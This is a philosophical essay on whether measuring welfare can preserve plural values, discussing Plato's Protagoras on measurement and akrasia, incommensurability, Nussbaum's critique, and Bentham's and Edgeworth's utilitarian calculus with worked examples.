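# Can a science of value preserve plural human values, or does measuring welfare change the values and the people measured?

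## What would a science of value measure, and what would it have to preserve?

In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, a science of measurement is a skill of choosing well by weighing all options in quantities of one thing. Utilitarians later made total human well-being the standard of right and wrong, and governments now compare policies using cost–benefit analysis and indices of well-being. Critics argue that goods such as friendship, justice, knowledge and pleasure have no common unit, so a single figure must leave out part of what makes each of them good. They also argue that believing in the figure and acting on it changes people's aims and character.

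The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1995) considers someone who must choose between playing a musical instrument and helping a friend. Suppose this person compares the options by pleasure, rating the music at six units and helping the friend at four. They choose the music. If the friend's gratitude would add three units, they help the friend instead. Either way, the friend counts in the decision only as a source of pleasure, and anything else that provided the same amount would count equally.

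Nussbaum, arguing on Aristotle's behalf, asks what unit could measure both music and friendship. In her argument, a chooser who measures both by the special value of music neglects friendship, one who measures both by the value of friendship neglects music, and one who measures them by something else, such as pleasure or efficiency, neglects both. This shows that the unit is not the same thing as the two goods, but it does not by itself show that a person who uses the unit must lose sight of them. A cook can weigh flour and butter on the same scales and still know which is which. A convinced hedonist would also deny that anything is neglected, because on that view pleasure is the only good in either option.

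### Welfare, and three theories of it

Welfare, or well-being, is what is good in itself for a person. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of something valuable only as a means to something else. Welfare is also narrower than value in general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates it from aesthetic and moral value. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for those who receive the money, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Welfarism is the view that well-being is the only value. Someone who rejects it may hold that a just society is better than an unjust one even if no person's life goes better for it. If that view is right, even a perfect measure of welfare would leave out the value of justice.

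Theories of welfare usually fall into three families. Derek Parfit made this division standard in 1984, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes and disputes it. According to hedonism, well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire-fulfilment theories, what is best for people is what best fulfils their desires throughout their lives. On the standard version, a desire is fulfilled if and only if the desired thing happens, whether or not the person feels anything. According to objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Friendship and knowledge are typical entries on the list.

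Theories of welfare would measure different things for a person who cares about both playing an instrument and a friend's recovery. A hedonist would compare pleasures. A desire theorist would ask what the person most wants over a whole life, which may include the friend's recovery even if the person never learns of it. A list theorist would count both friendship and musical accomplishment as goods, but a list alone doesn't determine how to weigh one against the other.

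Hedonism looks like the theory best suited to measurement, but eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo do not seem to share a single strand of pleasantness. Some hedonists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that colours also differ greatly from one another and are still all colours. But red is not more of a colour than blue, so the analogy supplies a common kind without the common quantity that measurement needs.

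### One basic good or several

Value monism is the view that there is only one basic kind of good, of which everything valuable has more or less. Value pluralism is the view that there are several, none reducible to another. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains what reduction means here: the beauty of a painting reduces to pleasure if there is nothing more to its being beautiful than the pleasure it gives to those who look at it. A pluralist about beauty and pleasure says that there is something more. (Political pluralism, which often goes by the same name, is a separate doctrine about how far governments may restrict people's freedom.)

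Monism, the view that there is a single good, dominated the history of philosophy, but only a few contemporary authors defend it, according to Blum (2023). It is attractively simple because much of the hard work is over once one knows what the single good is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* observes. But it may be too simple to fit ethical life as people live it. Pluralists must explain how different kinds of goods relate to one another and how people compare them.

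Monism would not necessarily make value simple to measure. Chang notes an argument that even a single value can have aspects that do not reduce to each other. The sharp rush of pleasure at good news, for example, is unlike the slow pleasure of an afternoon on a beach. If the argument is right, one could be a monist about pleasure and still have no simple quantity to add up.

### Scales, units and rankings

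The comparisons a measure supports depend on its type of scale. An ordinal scale ranks options without showing how far apart they are. A cardinal scale adds a unit, and Chang distinguishes two kinds, interval and ratio. On an interval scale, such as Fahrenheit, differences are meaningful but ratios are not. Water boils 180 degrees above its freezing point, but 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F, because 0°F does not mark an absence of heat. A ratio scale, such as a yardstick, has a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick.

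Adding up gains and losses of welfare requires a common unit, and saying that one life is twice as good as another also requires a true zero. Ranks provide neither. Researchers dispute which kind of scale existing instruments use. In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Larroulet Philippi asks whether happiness surveys and depression scales are quantitative or merely ordinal. He also asks whether they could develop the way the thermometer developed from the thermoscope, which showed that something had grown warmer but not by how many degrees. If a ten-point happiness survey is merely ordinal, a person who moves from 6 to 7 has become happier, but nobody can say that this step equals the one from 3 to 4.

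Two goods are incommensurable when no common unit can measure both. The word comes from Greek mathematics, where the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but no ratio of whole numbers expresses exactly how much longer. Chang points out that the real numbers later put both lengths on one scale, so the original example turned out not to be a genuine case of incommensurability. Defenders of measurement may find this encouraging, although the mathematicians knew from the start that they were comparing two lengths, and it is disputed whether friendship and music share any magnitude at all.

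Goods without a common unit can still be ranked. Suppose you can either help a friend who has just lost a parent or practice music exercises that can wait until tomorrow. We can see that helping is better even if there is no answer to how many units better it is.

Incomparability is a stronger claim. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. In the usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and they do not seem exactly equal either. Options are incomparable only in some particular respect. Two careers may be incomparable in the sense of purpose they bring but easy to rank in financial security. Incomparable options have no common unit, since a shared cardinal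 scale would rank them, but options with no common unit can still be comparable, as the bereaved friend shows.

Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. In the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh call two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good, which is close to what "incomparable" means here. Chang recommends reserving "incommensurable" for values that lack a common unit. That lets a writer deny that there is such a unit without seeming to deny that people can choose sensibly.

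### Nussbaum's four theses

Nussbaum divides the idea of a science of measurement into four claims. *Metricity* is the claim that in each choice, a rational chooser weighs the options by one value that they all share and that varies only in quantity. *Singleness* is the claim that this value is the same in every choice. *Consequentialism*, as she uses the word, is the claim that choices and actions are valuable only for the good results they produce. The fourth is a claim about which value there should be more of, and pleasure has been the best-known candidate since antiquity.

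Metricity and Consequentialism together imply maximising, where the rational act is the one that produces the most of whatever value is relevant to the case. Adding Singleness means that there is only one value to maximise in the whole of life.

Nussbaum says in a note that a person can accept some of these claims and reject others. A traveller who always compares trains by journey time and dinners by taste has a metric for each choice without believing that time and taste are one value. Someone who measured actions by a quality of the actions themselves, such as their degree of integrity, could hold Metricity and Singleness without Consequentialism. A government may judge its policies entirely by results while regarding longer lives and better schooling as different kinds of result. Chang likewise points out that what counts as the best consequences can vary from one choice to the next,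 so pursuing them need not presuppose a single unit.

On Nussbaum's reading, Aristotle rejects all four, but his arguments address different claims. His observation that people would want to see, remember and know even if these brought no pleasure counts against pleasure as the content, but leaves room for another candidate. His insistence that honour, practical wisdom and pleasure differ in what makes each of them good counts against Singleness. His example against Metricity comes from the *Politics*. If every superiority gave a claim to a share of political goods, citizens would have to settle how much height equals how much skill on the flute, which Aristotle thinks is impossible. The example is less decisive than it looks, because part of the absurdity surely comes from height having no bearing on good political activity, as Aristotle himself objects, rather than from the lack of a unit.

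A more modest position survives most of this. The philosopher Henry Richardson defines weak commensurability as the thesis that in any given conflict there is a true ranking of the options in terms of some value, which may be a different value each time. Strong commensurability requires the same value in every conflict. These two theses resemble Metricity and Singleness, except that Richardson requires a ranking where Nussbaum's Metricity requires quantities. Nussbaum accepts that her case against a common quantity is, as far as it goes, compatible with purely ordinal rankings. She also objects that a ranking shows only which option to take, not what the chooser gives up by taking it.

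### What it would mean to preserve plural goods

Suppose a town scores its residents' lives from 0 to 10 on both friendship and knowledge, then adds the two scores. A life with 8 for friendship and 2 for knowledge totals 10, and so does a life with 2 for friendship and 8 for knowledge. Someone who sees only the total can't tell these lives apart. At a minimum, preserving plural values would mean keeping the goods distinguishable in the record, which the town could do by reporting both scores.

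If the sociable resident's friendship score falls from 8 to 5 and the other score rises from 2 to 6, the total rises from 10 to 11 and hides the loss of friendship. A stricter test is that losses in one good stay visible when another gains. Separate columns help but do not guarantee this, because officials can publish the columns and then decide by the total alone.

Pluralists think the loss should stay in view even when a change is for the better, because a gain in one good need not cancel a loss in another. For Aristotle, as Nussbaum presents him, a life without friendship is seriously incomplete however much it contains of everything else. Chang gives the example of deciding whether to take a thrilling job in a city far from one's friends. If exciting work is no substitute for close friendship, either choice means losing something of value, even when one is better. Nussbaum applies this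 idea to public decisions. Suppose, for argument's sake, that Truman was right to order the bombing of Hiroshima as the least bad course open to him. He could have seen it simply as the best option, or also as an act that violated a genuine moral value and left him with a duty to make what reparation he could. Nussbaum argues that this difference matters, even though he would rank the options the same way in either case.

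The most demanding test is whether people continue to value each good for its own sake. Better records cannot ensure this, because it depends on people's motives. Aristotle held that a person who acts justly merely for a reward does not act virtuously. If he was right, and a measure led citizens to treat justice as a way to raise a score, the town could score highly on justice even though its citizens had little of the virtue.

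### Representation and influence

Logic, mathematics and the theory of value can help us work out whether numbers can keep goods distinguishable and losses visible. To find out whether measuring changes what people care about, we need evidence about how people behave and what they come to want. The first question is about representation and the second is about influence, and answering one doesn't settle the other. A crude total that nobody reads represents plural goods badly but doesn't change what anyone cares about. A careful table with a column for every good may represent them well and still change people's aims once their salaries depend on it.

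Plato hoped that believing all goods are the same would tame the passions that lead people astray. Nussbaum also thinks this belief could change people, but she fears the change. Her 1984 paper *Plato on Commensurability and Desire*, as quoted by the Diversity Reading List, warns that certain proposals in ethics and social choice theory could lead "to the end of human life as we currently know it" if people follow and live by them with rigour. Her prediction is therefore about people who believe in commensurability wholeheartedly, and it implies much less about an economist who uses an index at work but doesn't live by it.

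How much such a change would matter depends on the theory of welfare. If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, a metric that changes what people want also changes what is good for them, and their welfare could rise simply because they had come to want more of what the metric counts. A hedonist would ask only whether they now had more pleasure and less pain. An objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good would see a loss if friendships declined, even if nobody minded anymore.

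## Why did Plato think a science of measurement would save our lives?

People often know what would be best for them, do something else, and explain afterwards that pleasure got the better of them. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates argues that it is really ignorance, and that a skill of measuring pleasures and pains would cure it.

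Socrates is talking to Protagoras, a famous teacher who charges fees for making his pupils good citizens. They disagree about whether the virtues are one thing or several. Protagoras concedes that wisdom, temperance, justice and holiness are fairly alike, but insists that courage is different because plenty of ignorant and unjust people are very brave. Socrates wants to show that courage is a kind of knowledge too. He can't if fear regularly overrides knowledge, so he first has to address the common opinion that it does.

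### From "overcome by pleasure" to a bad bargain

Socrates says most people think of knowledge as a slave that passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. But he and Protagoras agree that someone who knows what is good and bad will act on that knowledge. In *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good*, Pasnau (2021) reads this as a point about the concept of knowledge. On his reading, both men reserve the word for an ideal state that guarantees right action, so anyone who acts badly didn't really know better. Weakness of will could still be common, since few people may ever reach that state.

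Socrates admits that the majority will not be convinced, and he starts again from things he expects them to accept. He suggests that when people call the pleasures of food, drink and sex bad, it is because they later bring disease and poverty, which are painful. People call physical training, military service and surgery good, although they hurt, because they lead to health, wealth and the safety of cities, and so in the end to pleasure or relief from pain. Socrates and Protagoras think the majority can't name any other end that makes a pleasure bad or a pain good, and they conclude on the majority's behalf that pleasure is the good and pain the bad.

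A pluralist should object that the only evidence for this step is that some imaginary opponents have no answer, when there are answers they could have given. Heavy drinking might be bad partly because the drinker neglects a friend, and military service might be good partly because it is fair to share in the defence of the city. Protagoras said a little earlier that some pleasant things are not good. Socrates tells the majority that they can still withdraw their agreement if they can say how the good differs from pleasure, and the rest of his argument depends on their not doing so.

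If pleasure and the good are the same, Socrates continues, either word can replace the other. Most people say that a man does something he knows is bad because pleasure overcomes him. After the replacement, he does something he knows is bad because the good overcomes him. Socrates imagines a rude questioner laughing at this and asking whether the good was worth the bad. It can't have been, or the man would have made no mistake. Goods can fail to be worth the evils only by being smaller or fewer. Being "overcome" therefore means taking a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good, and it's hard to see why anyone would knowingly do that.

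Socrates argues that near and distant pleasures differ only in how much pleasure and pain they contain. This is his reply to the objection that pleasure now is simply different from pleasure later. He compares a good chooser to a practised weigher, who puts everything on the scales, near and far, and takes whichever side has more pleasure.

### Near and distant pleasures

Socrates then has to explain why people so often choose badly. He compares their mistakes to errors of sight and hearing. An object looks larger when it is near, and a sound seems louder. If our welfare depended on choosing large things and avoiding small ones, we would need the art of measurement to protect us from "the power of appearance". On the majority's view, our welfare actually depends on choosing between pleasures and pains, which also look larger when they are near, so the same kind of art would save our lives.

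Suppose a woman can either stay late at a party on Saturday or leave early and go for a long walk on Sunday morning. Staying late would give her 6 units of pleasure, and the walk would give her 10. Suppose also that a pleasure looks smaller the further away it is in time, roughly as an object does in space, so that the pleasure's apparent size is its true size divided by one plus the number of days until it happens.

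| Seen from | Party on Saturday (true size 6) | Walk on Sunday (true size 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Saturday | 6 | 5 |
| Sunday | 3 | 10 |

On Tuesday the walk looks better, so she plans to leave early. On Saturday the party looks better, so she stays, and on Sunday she regrets it. Socrates describes much the same pattern when he says that appearances make people confuse large and small and change their minds about what they do. He promises that the art of measurement would bring peace of mind as well as better choices. Someone who had it would read 6 and 10 on all three days, so she would have no reason to change her mind.

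Socrates never explains how to obtain the figures 6 and 10 in the example. He talks of pleasures as larger or smaller, more or fewer, and greater or less in degree, but gives no rule for comparing many mild pleasures with one intense one. He also postpones the question of what sort of science this science of measurement is. Davies (2018) suggests in *The Measure of Pleasure* that Plato was responding to Eudoxus of Cnidus, a mathematician who may have proposed measuring pleasures by size, number and intensity. On this hypothesis, Plato either didn't fully understand the proposal or saw at once that it would not work.

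The example also differs from the failing that Socrates set out to explain. On Saturday the woman believes that the party is the greater pleasure. She is mistaken, but she doesn't act against her own judgment, and a correct measurement would be enough to put her right. The majority had in mind someone who says on Saturday night, "I know the walk would be better," and stays at the party anyway. Socrates claims to have ruled out this case too. He concludes that nobody who knows or even believes that a better action is open to him will carry on with the worse one, but the comparison with eyesight is not enough to establish this.

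### Why a common unit is not enough

Pasnau doubts that Socrates can derive a strict contradiction from the claim that someone knowingly takes more pain for the sake of less pleasure. Such a choice sounds foolish, but people do make foolish choices. Socrates could derive a contradiction by assuming that people always choose what they judge to be most pleasant, but that is close to what he is trying to prove. Pasnau thinks the argument shows instead that such a choice would be psychologically impossible for someone who saw every good as the same kind of thing.

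He gives the example of a blood donor whose nurse offers two needles that work equally well, though one hurts more. Without some bizarre further story, we couldn't make sense of a donor who preferred the more painful one. If all goods were amounts of a single pleasure, every choice would be like this one.

According to Pasnau, Socrates needs goods to be homogeneous, meaning that they differ in nothing that matters except amount. A common unit would not have the same effect. Shoes and groceries both have prices in the same currency, yet a shopper may find shoes irresistible while knowing that they are worth less than other things the money could buy. Any other single good would serve as well as pleasure if it were equally uniform.

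Akrasia returns when goods differ in kind. Suppose that the party offers the company of old friends and the walk offers quiet and exercise. The woman judges the walk better, and might even say how much better. But the walk doesn't replace her friends' company, so she can still want that company after deciding to leave. If the two options differed only in how much of one pleasure they offered, the better one would include everything that attracted her to the other.

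Even if all goods were in fact homogeneous, this would not help a person who didn't see them that way. If she believes that friendship is good in itself, it will attract her even if pleasure is really the only good. For the same reason, Socrates can swap "good" and "pleasure" in a description of a man's thoughts only if the man accepts that they name the same thing. Otherwise, the man may know that what he is doing is bad without thinking of it as painful on balance.

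Even homogeneity may not be enough to rule out weakness of will. Both of Pasnau's needles would hurt now, so his example leaves out the effect of delay. People put off going to the dentist although they know that waiting will make the treatment more painful. We have no trouble understanding them, even though their options contain only pain and they know which pain is greater. To rule out this sort of weakness, Socrates also has to assume that the nearness of a pleasure or pain doesn't in itself affect our choice once we know its true size. A defender might say that the reluctant patient hasn't really grasped that the two pains differ only in amount. But unless we can tell who has grasped this without seeing who goes to the dentist, the claim that people who grasp it are never weak-willed is true by definition.

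### A description of people, or a demand for new ones?

Socrates may not accept the hedonism he argues from. Plato has him reject it in other dialogues, and Mann and de Harven (2018), in *Pleasure, Pain, and the Unity of the Soul in Plato's Protagoras*, argue that he never commits himself to it here either. On their reading, he is testing Protagoras by drawing out what follows from his answers. The argument would then show that ordinary people hold inconsistent views, because they can name no good except pleasure yet blame pleasure for keeping them from the good. That would count against the majority, but it would give no reason to think that one measure fits all goods.

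In *The Protagoras*, a chapter of *The Fragility of Goodness*, Nussbaum (2001) takes the science of measurement more seriously than the hedonism in Plato's dialogue. She thinks that Plato's radical proposals respond to the harm uncontrolled luck does in human lives, and that he saw removing this exposure to luck as a main task of philosophy. A science that could do this would need a unit of measurement. On her reading, Plato is committed to finding a unit, and pleasure stands in for it as a candidate that most people will accept.

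If Nussbaum is right, the science doesn't describe how people already choose. Someone who loves a friend and also loves music doesn't normally regard them as two amounts of one thing, and would have to learn to. The science would cure weakness of will by altering what people want, which is the kind of change Nussbaum fears.

Richardson (1990), in *Measurement, pleasure, and practical science in Plato's Protagoras*, argues that nothing in the dialogue requires goods to have a common unit and that Socrates' arguments work without one. He thinks this will disappoint readers who come to the dialogue from utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and expect an argument that rational choice requires such a unit. He points out that neither hedonism nor a common unit implies the other. Chang's sharp and slow pleasures show how a hedonist could do without one. Richardson claims only to remove the reasons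 for finding the idea of a common unit in the text, not to prove that Plato didn't have it in mind.

To say that a man accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good, Socrates needs to know which was greater, but not by how much. The woman at the party could do without the figures 6 and 10 as long as she ranked the walk first. A science that only ranked goods would require much less of people, because they could rank different goods and still value each for what it is.

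But a ranking alone doesn't explain why nobody could act against it. The shopper who can't resist shoes has a ranking too, and she acts against it. Socrates could assume that people always pursue what they rank highest. His science would then describe people as they are, but he would be assuming the point in dispute. Pasnau allows that hedonism may be compatible with having no common unit, but he thinks the argument still shows why Plato would want one, and homogeneity as well.

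Pasnau concludes that the argument holds only for idealised people, who see in every choice that one uniform value is at stake. Someone who merely agrees with hedonism in a discussion may still give in to appearances later. Several details of the text support him. Socrates makes his argument conditional on the majority being content with a pleasant life and unable to name any other good. He describes people without the art of measurement as confused, changeable and full of regret, which is how weak-willed people behave. He also calls measuring an art and a science, which would be grand terms for just the ability to allow for distance.

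Plato has Socrates say flatly that no one willingly goes after what he thinks is evil, and that it is not in human nature to do so. This is the obvious evidence against Pasnau. Pasnau replies that the historical Socrates did deny akrasia, as Aristotle reports, and that Plato gave this famous doctrine a new argument that supports only part of it. He admits that the historical part is speculative. Philosophically, though, his version seems to me the easiest of the three to defend, since it doesn't require us to deny that akrasia happens.

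This would disappoint anyone who hoped that the science would help ordinary people, because it would protect only those who had already stopped seeing friendship, knowledge and pleasure as different kinds of good. Plato may have been willing to accept this. In *Phaedo*, as in *Protagoras*, he separates people by the standard they use. According to *Commensuration and Currency in Plato's Phaedo*, Socrates suggests in that dialogue that philosophers use wisdom as their currency, while everyone else uses pleasure.

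In the *Republic*, Plato describes a man called Leontius who wants to look at some corpses and is disgusted with himself for wanting to. He struggles, gives in and curses his eyes. *Agency in Plato's Republic* treats this as the dialogue's strongest evidence for akrasia in the strict sense. Many scholars have supposed that Plato divided the soul into three parts partly to make room for akrasia. Wilburn disagrees in *Akrasia and the Rule of Appetite in Plato's Protagoras and Republic*, arguing that Plato was more concerned with which part of the soul rules. On either view, Leontius is a problem for the science of measurement, because he doesn't seem to have misjudged the size of anything.

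### Passion and character

After rejecting akrasia, Socrates returns to courage and defines fear as the expectation of evil. Nobody willingly goes towards what he expects to be evil, so brave people don't knowingly face dreadful things. Going to war is honourable, and Protagoras has agreed that whatever is honourable is also good and pleasant, so a coward who refuses to go is wrong about what is dreadful. Courage is therefore the knowledge of what is and isn't to be feared. Storey, in *Sex, Wealth, & Courage*, takes the definition of fear to show how far Socrates' position extends. On this account, fear is itself a belief about the future, not a separate force that knowledge has to overcome.

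Protagoras begins with a different view, that boldness can come from skill, rage or madness, but courage comes from a person's constitution and the proper nurture of the soul. By the end of the argument he has stopped answering and tells Socrates to finish by himself.

The *Magna Moralia*, an ancient work on ethics attributed to Aristotle but possibly not by him, criticizes this way of thinking (1182a, quoted in Lightbody, 2023, *On Becoming Fearful Quickly*). It argues that Socrates turned the virtues into sciences, which belong to the reasoning part of the soul. He therefore did away with the part that doesn't reason, and with it "passion and character".

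Lightbody also explains what Aristotle thought was missing. Aristotle compared the weak-willed to people who get drunk quickly on little wine. Two guests may know equally well what a third glass will do to them, yet habit and bodily condition can make one of them much less able to act on that knowledge. Lightbody thinks Socrates could accept much of this, and finds in another dialogue, the *Meno*, the idea that bad choices can damage a person's capacity to choose, so that a coward becomes easily frightened by small dangers. Socrates would then have a reason to care about character, though mainly because good character keeps a person's measurements accurate.

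The complaint is that Socrates's theory of virtue leaves out passion and character, not that people who believed it would lose either. But Socrates does want people to act on what he says. He tells the majority that they fare badly because they mistake ignorance for something else, and so won't pay to send their children to Protagoras and his colleagues, who claim to cure it. This advertisement is plainly somewhat ironic, but a parent who took it at face value would try to make a frightened child brave by correcting the child's estimate of the danger, and would see no need for the nurture of the soul that Protagoras had recommended.

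## What did the utilitarians assume about human nature?

Socrates never explained how anyone could find out that a party offers 6 units of pleasure and a walk 10. More than two thousand years later, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham gave lawmakers a list of seven dimensions of pleasure and pain to look for and a procedure for adding up pleasures and pains.

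### Bentham's sum

For Bentham, the value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Anyone judging an act must also consider fecundity, the chance that a pleasure will lead to more pleasures or a pain to more pains, and purity, the chance that it won't lead to feelings of the opposite kind. The seventh factor is extent, the number of people affected. Bentham starts with one person, adds up the pleasures and pains the act would cause at first and later on, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. He then does the same for everyone else affected and adds up the results.

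Suppose a town is deciding whether to hold an evening concert in a park. Bentham gives no rule in this chapter for combining the dimensions, but an obvious choice is to multiply intensity by duration in hours and by probability. We can leave out nearness because everything happens within a few days.

| | Each listener | Each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| First effect | Music: 3 × 2 hours = +6 | Noise: 2 × 2 hours = −4 |
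| Later pleasure | Half a chance of a new hobby worth 8 = +4 | None |
| Later pain | Half a chance of a headache worth −4 = −2 | Certain tiredness: 1 × 3 hours = −3 |
| Balance | +8 | −7 |

With 100 listeners and 20 neighbours, the total is 800 − 140 = 660, so the town should hold the concert.

The arithmetic is easy once we have the figures for intensity, but Bentham doesn't say how to get them. He did not expect people to do the whole calculation before every moral judgment or law, but he thought they could keep it in view and would reason more exactly the closer they came to it. According to *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013), he knew that legislators have only indirect access to other people's feelings. In his manuscripts he contrasted pleasure with money, which can be divided and counted. He proposed using money as the measure anyway, though he accepted that it might not measure an injury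 to someone's honour.

Bentham also differs from Socrates about time. Socrates thinks nearness makes a pleasure look larger than it is. Bentham lists nearness among the things that affect a pleasure's value, and points out that buyers pay more for land they can have sooner. The woman who stays at the party on Saturday might therefore be able to defend her choice with Bentham's list, depending on how much weight nearness gets.

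### Edgeworth's perfect instrument

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth tried to supply the missing unit in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He proposed the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, an idea he took from experimental work on sensation. He then imagined a perfect instrument, a "hedonimeter", that would continuously record a person's level of pleasure as a line on a moving surface. The line would flicker with the passions, steady during intellectual work and sometimes stay near zero for hours. The person's happiness over any period would be the area under the line, so three units of pleasure for two hours and one unit for the next four would make 10.

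If hᵢ(t) is the height of person i's pleasure at time t, the quantity that a utilitarian should maximise is

W = Σᵢ ∫ hᵢ(t) dt,

which adds up the areas for all beings that can feel, through all future time. Edgeworth admitted that real comparisons would be vague, but thought them no vaguer than the marks an examiner gives for excellence. He also thought that a large number of rough estimates of other people's pleasures could make up for the inaccuracy of each one.

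Edgeworth argues that every barely noticeable increase in pleasure is worth as much as any other. If you preferred one of them, he says, it would have to be because it was more pleasant, and then it would contain at least two noticeable increases. The argument works only because he sets aside every motive except pleasure, saying that other motives either don't exist or aren't relevant. A pluralist could prefer a barely noticeable improvement in a friendship to an equally slight improvement in dinner, without thinking it any more pleasant.

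Edgeworth did not claim to have proved the point. He said that the equality of the units exists less in fact than "in the limit of perfect evolution", because people still value units of pleasure differently depending on how distant they are or what kind of pleasure they belong to. His argument therefore holds for idealised people who have yet to evolve. On Pasnau's reading, Plato's argument also holds only for idealised people.

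Critics attack a somewhat more naive view than the one the utilitarians held. They charge the utilitarians with assuming that all motives aim at one thing, that pleasures differ only in quantity, that a person matters only as a place where utility occurs, and that people's wants exist before they are measured and aren't changed by measurement. The utilitarians' own texts support some of these charges much better than others.

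### Do all motives aim at pleasure?

Bentham opens his book by saying that nature has put us under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which determine both what we ought to do and what we will do. The theory leaves room for unselfish motives. John Stuart Mill, who grew up among Bentham's followers and became the best known of them, acknowledged in his essay *Bentham* (1838) that Bentham recognised sympathy as well as self-interest. Edgeworth went further and thought the typical person of his day was somewhere between an egoist and a utilitarian, counting a neighbour's happiness as a fraction of his own. If the fraction is one half, such a person will give up 4 units of pleasure so that his neighbour can have 10, which he counts as 5.

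Mill complained that self-interest and sympathy leave out much of what moves people. He thought Bentham's list of motives had no proper place for conscience, the sense of honour, the love of beauty, the love of order or the desire to be a better person for its own sake. A cabinetmaker who carefully finishes the back of a drawer, where no customer will look, may be doing it for neither her own comfort nor anyone else's. Mill thought Bentham had such feelings himself, but cared so much about the general happiness that he mistook all his other unselfish feelings for that concern.

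Bentham could reply that the cabinetmaker enjoys knowing that the drawer is well made. But she may enjoy it because she cares about good work, in which case the pleasure doesn't explain the caring. Another defense is to make Bentham's claim true by definition. The economist William Stanley Jevons, in a passage cited in *Bentham on Mensuration*, remarked that if we call every motive that attracts us "pleasure", nobody can deny that pleasure governs all our actions. But if we define pleasure this broadly, we no longer have any reason to expect a common quantity, because giving the love of beauty and the love of food the same name doesn't give them a shared unit.

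### Is one pleasure as good as another?

Mill misquoted Bentham in a now-famous line as saying that, if the quantity of pleasure is equal, push-pin, a simple children's game, is as good as poetry. In *The Rationale of Reward*, Bentham wrote that push-pin has the same value as music and poetry if we put prejudice aside. He added that everyone can play push-pin while only a few people enjoy poetry, and he distrusted poets because he thought they relied on falsehoods.

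Vergara (2011) argues in *Bentham and Mill on the “Quality” of Pleasures* that critics have exaggerated the difference between Bentham and Mill. For a utilitarian, the value of an activity is its contribution to a happy life, including its later effects, so it is not the same as how pleasant the activity is at the time. Bentham also distinguished many kinds of pleasure. But he says that the same calculation applies to pleasure in whatever shape it appears, so a difference in kind affects the sum only if it changes intensity, duration or another dimension. The critics are unfair to Bentham as an observer of pleasures, but they seem right about how he valued them.

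Mill rejected this. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, quotes his claim in *Utilitarianism* that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others, and that it would be absurd to judge pleasure by quantity alone when we consider quality in everything else. To find out which of two pleasures is better, Mill asks people who know both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, it is the more desirable. If they disagree, he accepts the majority's opinion. He thought they would choose pleasures that use the higher faculties, even if these brought more discontent, and he concluded that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

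Whether Mill's higher and lower pleasures fit on a single scale depends on how strongly his judges prefer the higher ones. If the judges would exchange an hour of poetry for 50 hours of push-pin, Bentham could give poetry a larger number. But Mill also describes judges who would not give up the higher pleasure for any quantity of the lower one. If an hour of push-pin is worth 1 and an hour of poetry is worth any finite number, enough hours of push-pin will equal the poetry. These judges therefore can't be adding up units of one thing. They rank poetry first and consider the amount of push-pin only when the amounts of poetry are equal. That would be a strange way to live, since it would mean giving up every game for one more minute with a poem.

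The philosopher G. E. Moore objected that if quality counts in addition to quantity, pleasure can't be the only good. Vergara replies that Mill often uses "quality" for any difference other than quantity, like the difference between a gallon of water and a gallon of wine, without implying that one is better. This clears up a confusion about the word, but Mill's judges do say which pleasure is better. If they mean that it adds more pleasure to life as a whole, they are still comparing quantities. But if they mean something else, Moore's objection has some force.

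In his 1982 essay *The Diversity of Goods*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people regard some aims, such as integrity or Christian charity, as higher than others, and that this ranking doesn't simply reflect how much they want them. People who value integrity think someone who doesn't care about it is a worse person, but they wouldn't think that of someone who doesn't care for oysters. Taylor suspects that utilitarianism attracts people partly because it promises to replace these disputed contrasts with exact calculation. That would explain why utilitarians ignore the contrasts, but it wouldn't show that the contrasts are mistaken.

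A utilitarian can answer that ranking other people's aims is dangerous, because those with the power to decide which pleasures are higher have tended to choose their own. Mill reports that Bentham thought it despotic for a moralist, just as for a ruler, to tell people what they should enjoy. This danger is a good reason to keep such rankings out of much of the law, but a weaker reason to deny that some aims are higher than others. Taylor can reply that utilitarians themselves admire impartial benevolence as higher than selfishness.

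### Does it matter whose pleasure it is?

If one person put up with a bad night's sleep to hear a concert, her enjoyment could make up for her tiredness. In the park example, the 20 neighbours get the tiredness while other people get the enjoyment. Bentham adds up enjoyment and tiredness the same way in both cases.

Edgeworth compares distributing the means to happiness with sharing a fixed supply of fuel among engines of different efficiency to get the most energy. He concludes that people with more capacity for pleasure should have more of the means to it. His rule that any individual who feels a unit of pleasure for a unit of time should "count for one" gives equal weight to units of pleasure rather than to people. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes how he modelled each individual as a mathematical function that includes a capacity for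 pleasure.

So neither Edgeworth nor Bentham thought people were all alike. Bentham warned that the same nominal punishment is not the same real punishment for people in different circumstances, and gave the example of taking pen and ink from a prisoner who writes for a living. Critics who say that utilitarians treat human beings as uniform are wrong about both men. A better objection is that, for them, these differences matter only because they change total happiness.

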